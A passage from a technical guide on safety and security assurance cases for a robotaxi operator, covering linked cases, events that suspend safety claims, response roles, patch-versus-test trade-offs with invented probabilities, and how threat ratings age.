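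For the robotaxi operator, sensible synchronisation points would be before every release, after any serious vulnerability report and whenever the signing keys change. The York guidance on PAS 11281 suggests that the security team should bring to these meetings any concerns that can change the boundaries of the system, the list of parts that could affect safety, the people involved or the validity of the safety team's assumptions. For example, a safety engineer might leave the telematics unit out of the analysis until a security engineer explains that it can send commands to the engine.

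A joint case and two linked cases differ less than they seem to. Chowdhury and colleagues' joint template divides maintenance into a safety branch and a security branch one level down. Two linked cases must still share at least the list of validated configurations and an agreed answer to each conflict.

There is little evidence about which approach makes vehicles safer. Johnson's thesis reports a partial evaluation in which the framework had "some utility". The British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) warns that unmanaged tensions between safety, security and the way people use a system can add ways for it to fail. It also notes a lack of practical examples of integrating this work with secure design.

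Separate but linked safety and security cases seem better for an operator that releases software every month, because the security team can revise its case without waiting for the whole safety review. But each team may assume the other has dealt with a problem, so every link should be a written claim with a named owner. For example, the safety case might rely on the claim that no single employee can release a software image, and the head of security would own that claim. A company with five engineers is probably better off with one document.

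### Events that suspend a claim

BSI's 2018 code recommends reviewing a safety case every year, and more often when threats change quickly. An operator that releases software monthly would make 12 releases between yearly reviews, so it also needs rules for responding to particular events. These rules can include suspending a claim, meaning the operator stops relying on it until new evidence arrives, even though the claim may turn out to be true.

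| Event | Suspended claim | First response | Evidence that restores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the Director's online keys | Cars install only complete, current releases | Stop all updates and compare every car's attested hashes with the list | New keys in every car, and hashes that match one validated configuration |
| Somebody may have copied three image-signing keys | Only approved images can get valid signatures | Take the cars out of service | New keys, and an inspection of each car |
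| A car reports a model hash that nobody recognises | That car runs a validated configuration | Park the car and preserve its storage | An explanation of where the file came from, and a clean installation |
| Researchers publish a flaw in the telematics unit | Cars keep running what they installed | Reopen every defeater card that relies on the unit | A tested fix, or tests showing that the flaw doesn't lead to the driving computer |
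| A labelling company discovers that an employee altered labels | The validated configuration is acceptably safe | Identify every model trained on those labels | A model retrained on checked data, with new test results |

An unexplained hash often has an innocent cause, such as a damaged file or a test version that an engineer forgot to remove. But if two cars report the same unknown hash, they have almost certainly received the same file, because random damage would give them different hashes. The operator should then stop all updates while it searches the fleet. It should not reinstall version 8 straight away, because that could destroy the evidence of how the file got there.

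The operator can restore some claims one car at a time. If the image-signing keys are stolen, the depots need 50 days to inspect the whole fleet, but 200 cars can return to service each day, so the average car waits about 25 days. If the thief has only the Director's online keys and the affected computers do full verification, the operator may be able to replace the keys over the air. It would then have to decide whether attested hashes are strong enough evidence to skip the inspections.

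UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. A suitable indicator for update attacks would be the number of cars whose attested hash isn't on the approved list. The target is zero, and any higher count should be investigated.

A draft UN guidance document would widen the list of security events that manufacturers must report under the new regulation. The existing wording refers to a compromised safety-relevant computer, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposal would replace this with any cybersecurity threat to such a computer that the manufacturer identifies. This fits with suspending a claim before anyone has proved an attack. It could also overwhelm regulators with reports, because scanning tools constantly find possible weaknesses.

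### Who suspends a claim and who restores it

BSI recommends that a company name the people who judge whether an event is a security incident, and those with the authority to act on it. The company should assess each event as soon as possible, and within 24 hours.

For some events, 24 hours is far too long, because a bad release could cause about 2,000 serious crashes in that time. The simplest decisions should therefore be automatic. For example, a car with an unknown model hash should not start a trip. Even if every car had one false alarm a year, this rule would wrongly stop only about 27 cars a day.

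A person should make decisions that affect many cars. It makes sense to let one on-duty safety officer suspend a claim at any hour, but to require both the safety and security leads to restore it, because restoring a claim by mistake can kill someone, whereas a mistaken suspension means some lost rides. The manager responsible for revenue shouldn't have a veto over either decision.

The code also points out that attackers sometimes target a company's response systems along with its products. For instance, an attacker who has taken over the operator's email could send the duty officer a reassuring message that appears to come from a colleague. The people on the list therefore need another way to reach each other. The code recommends practising the response plan at least once a year.

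### Patching fast or testing first

When researchers find a flaw in the cars' software, the operator has to balance fixing it quickly against testing the fix properly. Delay gives attackers more time to use the flaw, but a fix that hasn't been properly tested leaves the cars running an unvalidated configuration.

BSI's code recommends that the severity of the problem determine how quickly an update goes out, but that the company assess the update's effect on safety first. It also recommends that a designated person approve any decision to delay an update and document the reasons. The code gives no guidance on how to weigh the risk of delaying an update against the risk that the update itself makes the vehicle less safe.

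A rough calculation can help. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that an attacker uses the flaw to take over the fleet, and that such an attack would cause 83 serious crashes before the cars stopped. Suppose also that a faulty fix would add 1.8 serious crashes a day and that the operator would take a week to notice, for a total of 12.6 crashes. The table compares a small correction to the telematics software with a retrained detection model. All the probabilities are invented.

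| Testing before release | Chance that the telematics fix is faulty | Expected crashes | Chance that the retrained model is faulty | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.25 | 20% | 2.52 |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 0.15 | 15% | 1.97 |
| 14 days | 0.1% | 1.17 | 1% | 1.29 |

One day of testing is best for the telematics fix, because a short test catches most mistakes and another 13 days of exposure would cause more harm than the extra testing would prevent. The retrained model is worth testing for the full 14 days.

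The answer changes if attackers are already using the flaw. With a 1% chance of an attack each day, waiting 14 days leads to almost 12 expected crashes for either kind of fix. If the cars have to keep driving, the operator should then release even the retrained model immediately. But it can also take the cars off the road until the tests are finished, which would be the right decision at that level of risk.

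Less drastic measures can also gain time. If the flaw is in the Bluetooth software, the operator may be able to turn Bluetooth off. If a particular kind of traffic cone triggers a backdoor in the model, the cars can avoid roadworks while engineers retrain the model. Each measure changes the configuration or the driving conditions, so it needs its own quick check.

The operator should decide in advance which fixes qualify for the short test. A fix shouldn't qualify just because it changes only the telematics software, since the Jeep update of October 2025 did only that and still cut drive power. The engineers have to show that the component can't interfere with driving, for example by making it fail on a test track. After an urgent release, they should finish the remaining tests. Until then, the safety case should list the missing results as an open defeater.

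### How threat assumptions age

The chance of an attack in that calculation will change over time, and so will the feasibility ratings in a threat analysis. A braking test from 2026 still applies in 2030 if the car has the same software and brakes. But an estimate that an attack needs an expert and a month of work may be out of date by then, even if the car hasn't changed. BSI's code notes that people turn difficult attacks into ready-made tools, which less skilled attackers can then use.

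AI could let people with less skill carry out update attacks that used to need an expert, so the operator shouldn't assume that the skill an attack requires will stay scarce for the life of a car.

In the earlier threat analysis, the attack on a single online signing key was one point short of a high feasibility rating. If the attack required only a moderately skilled person with an AI model, rather than an expert, the risk value would rise from 4 to 5 even if the operator changed nothing.

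The design with offline keys scored 52 points. If the time needed fell from over six months to a month, and the attacker needed one moderately skilled person instead of several experts, the total would still be 32. That is well above the 25 points for very low feasibility, because an AI model can't easily help an attacker get into three separate safes. The operator should therefore record each attack's margin as well as its rating. A rating with only one point to spare should be rechecked before every release, while one with 27 can probably wait for the yearly review.
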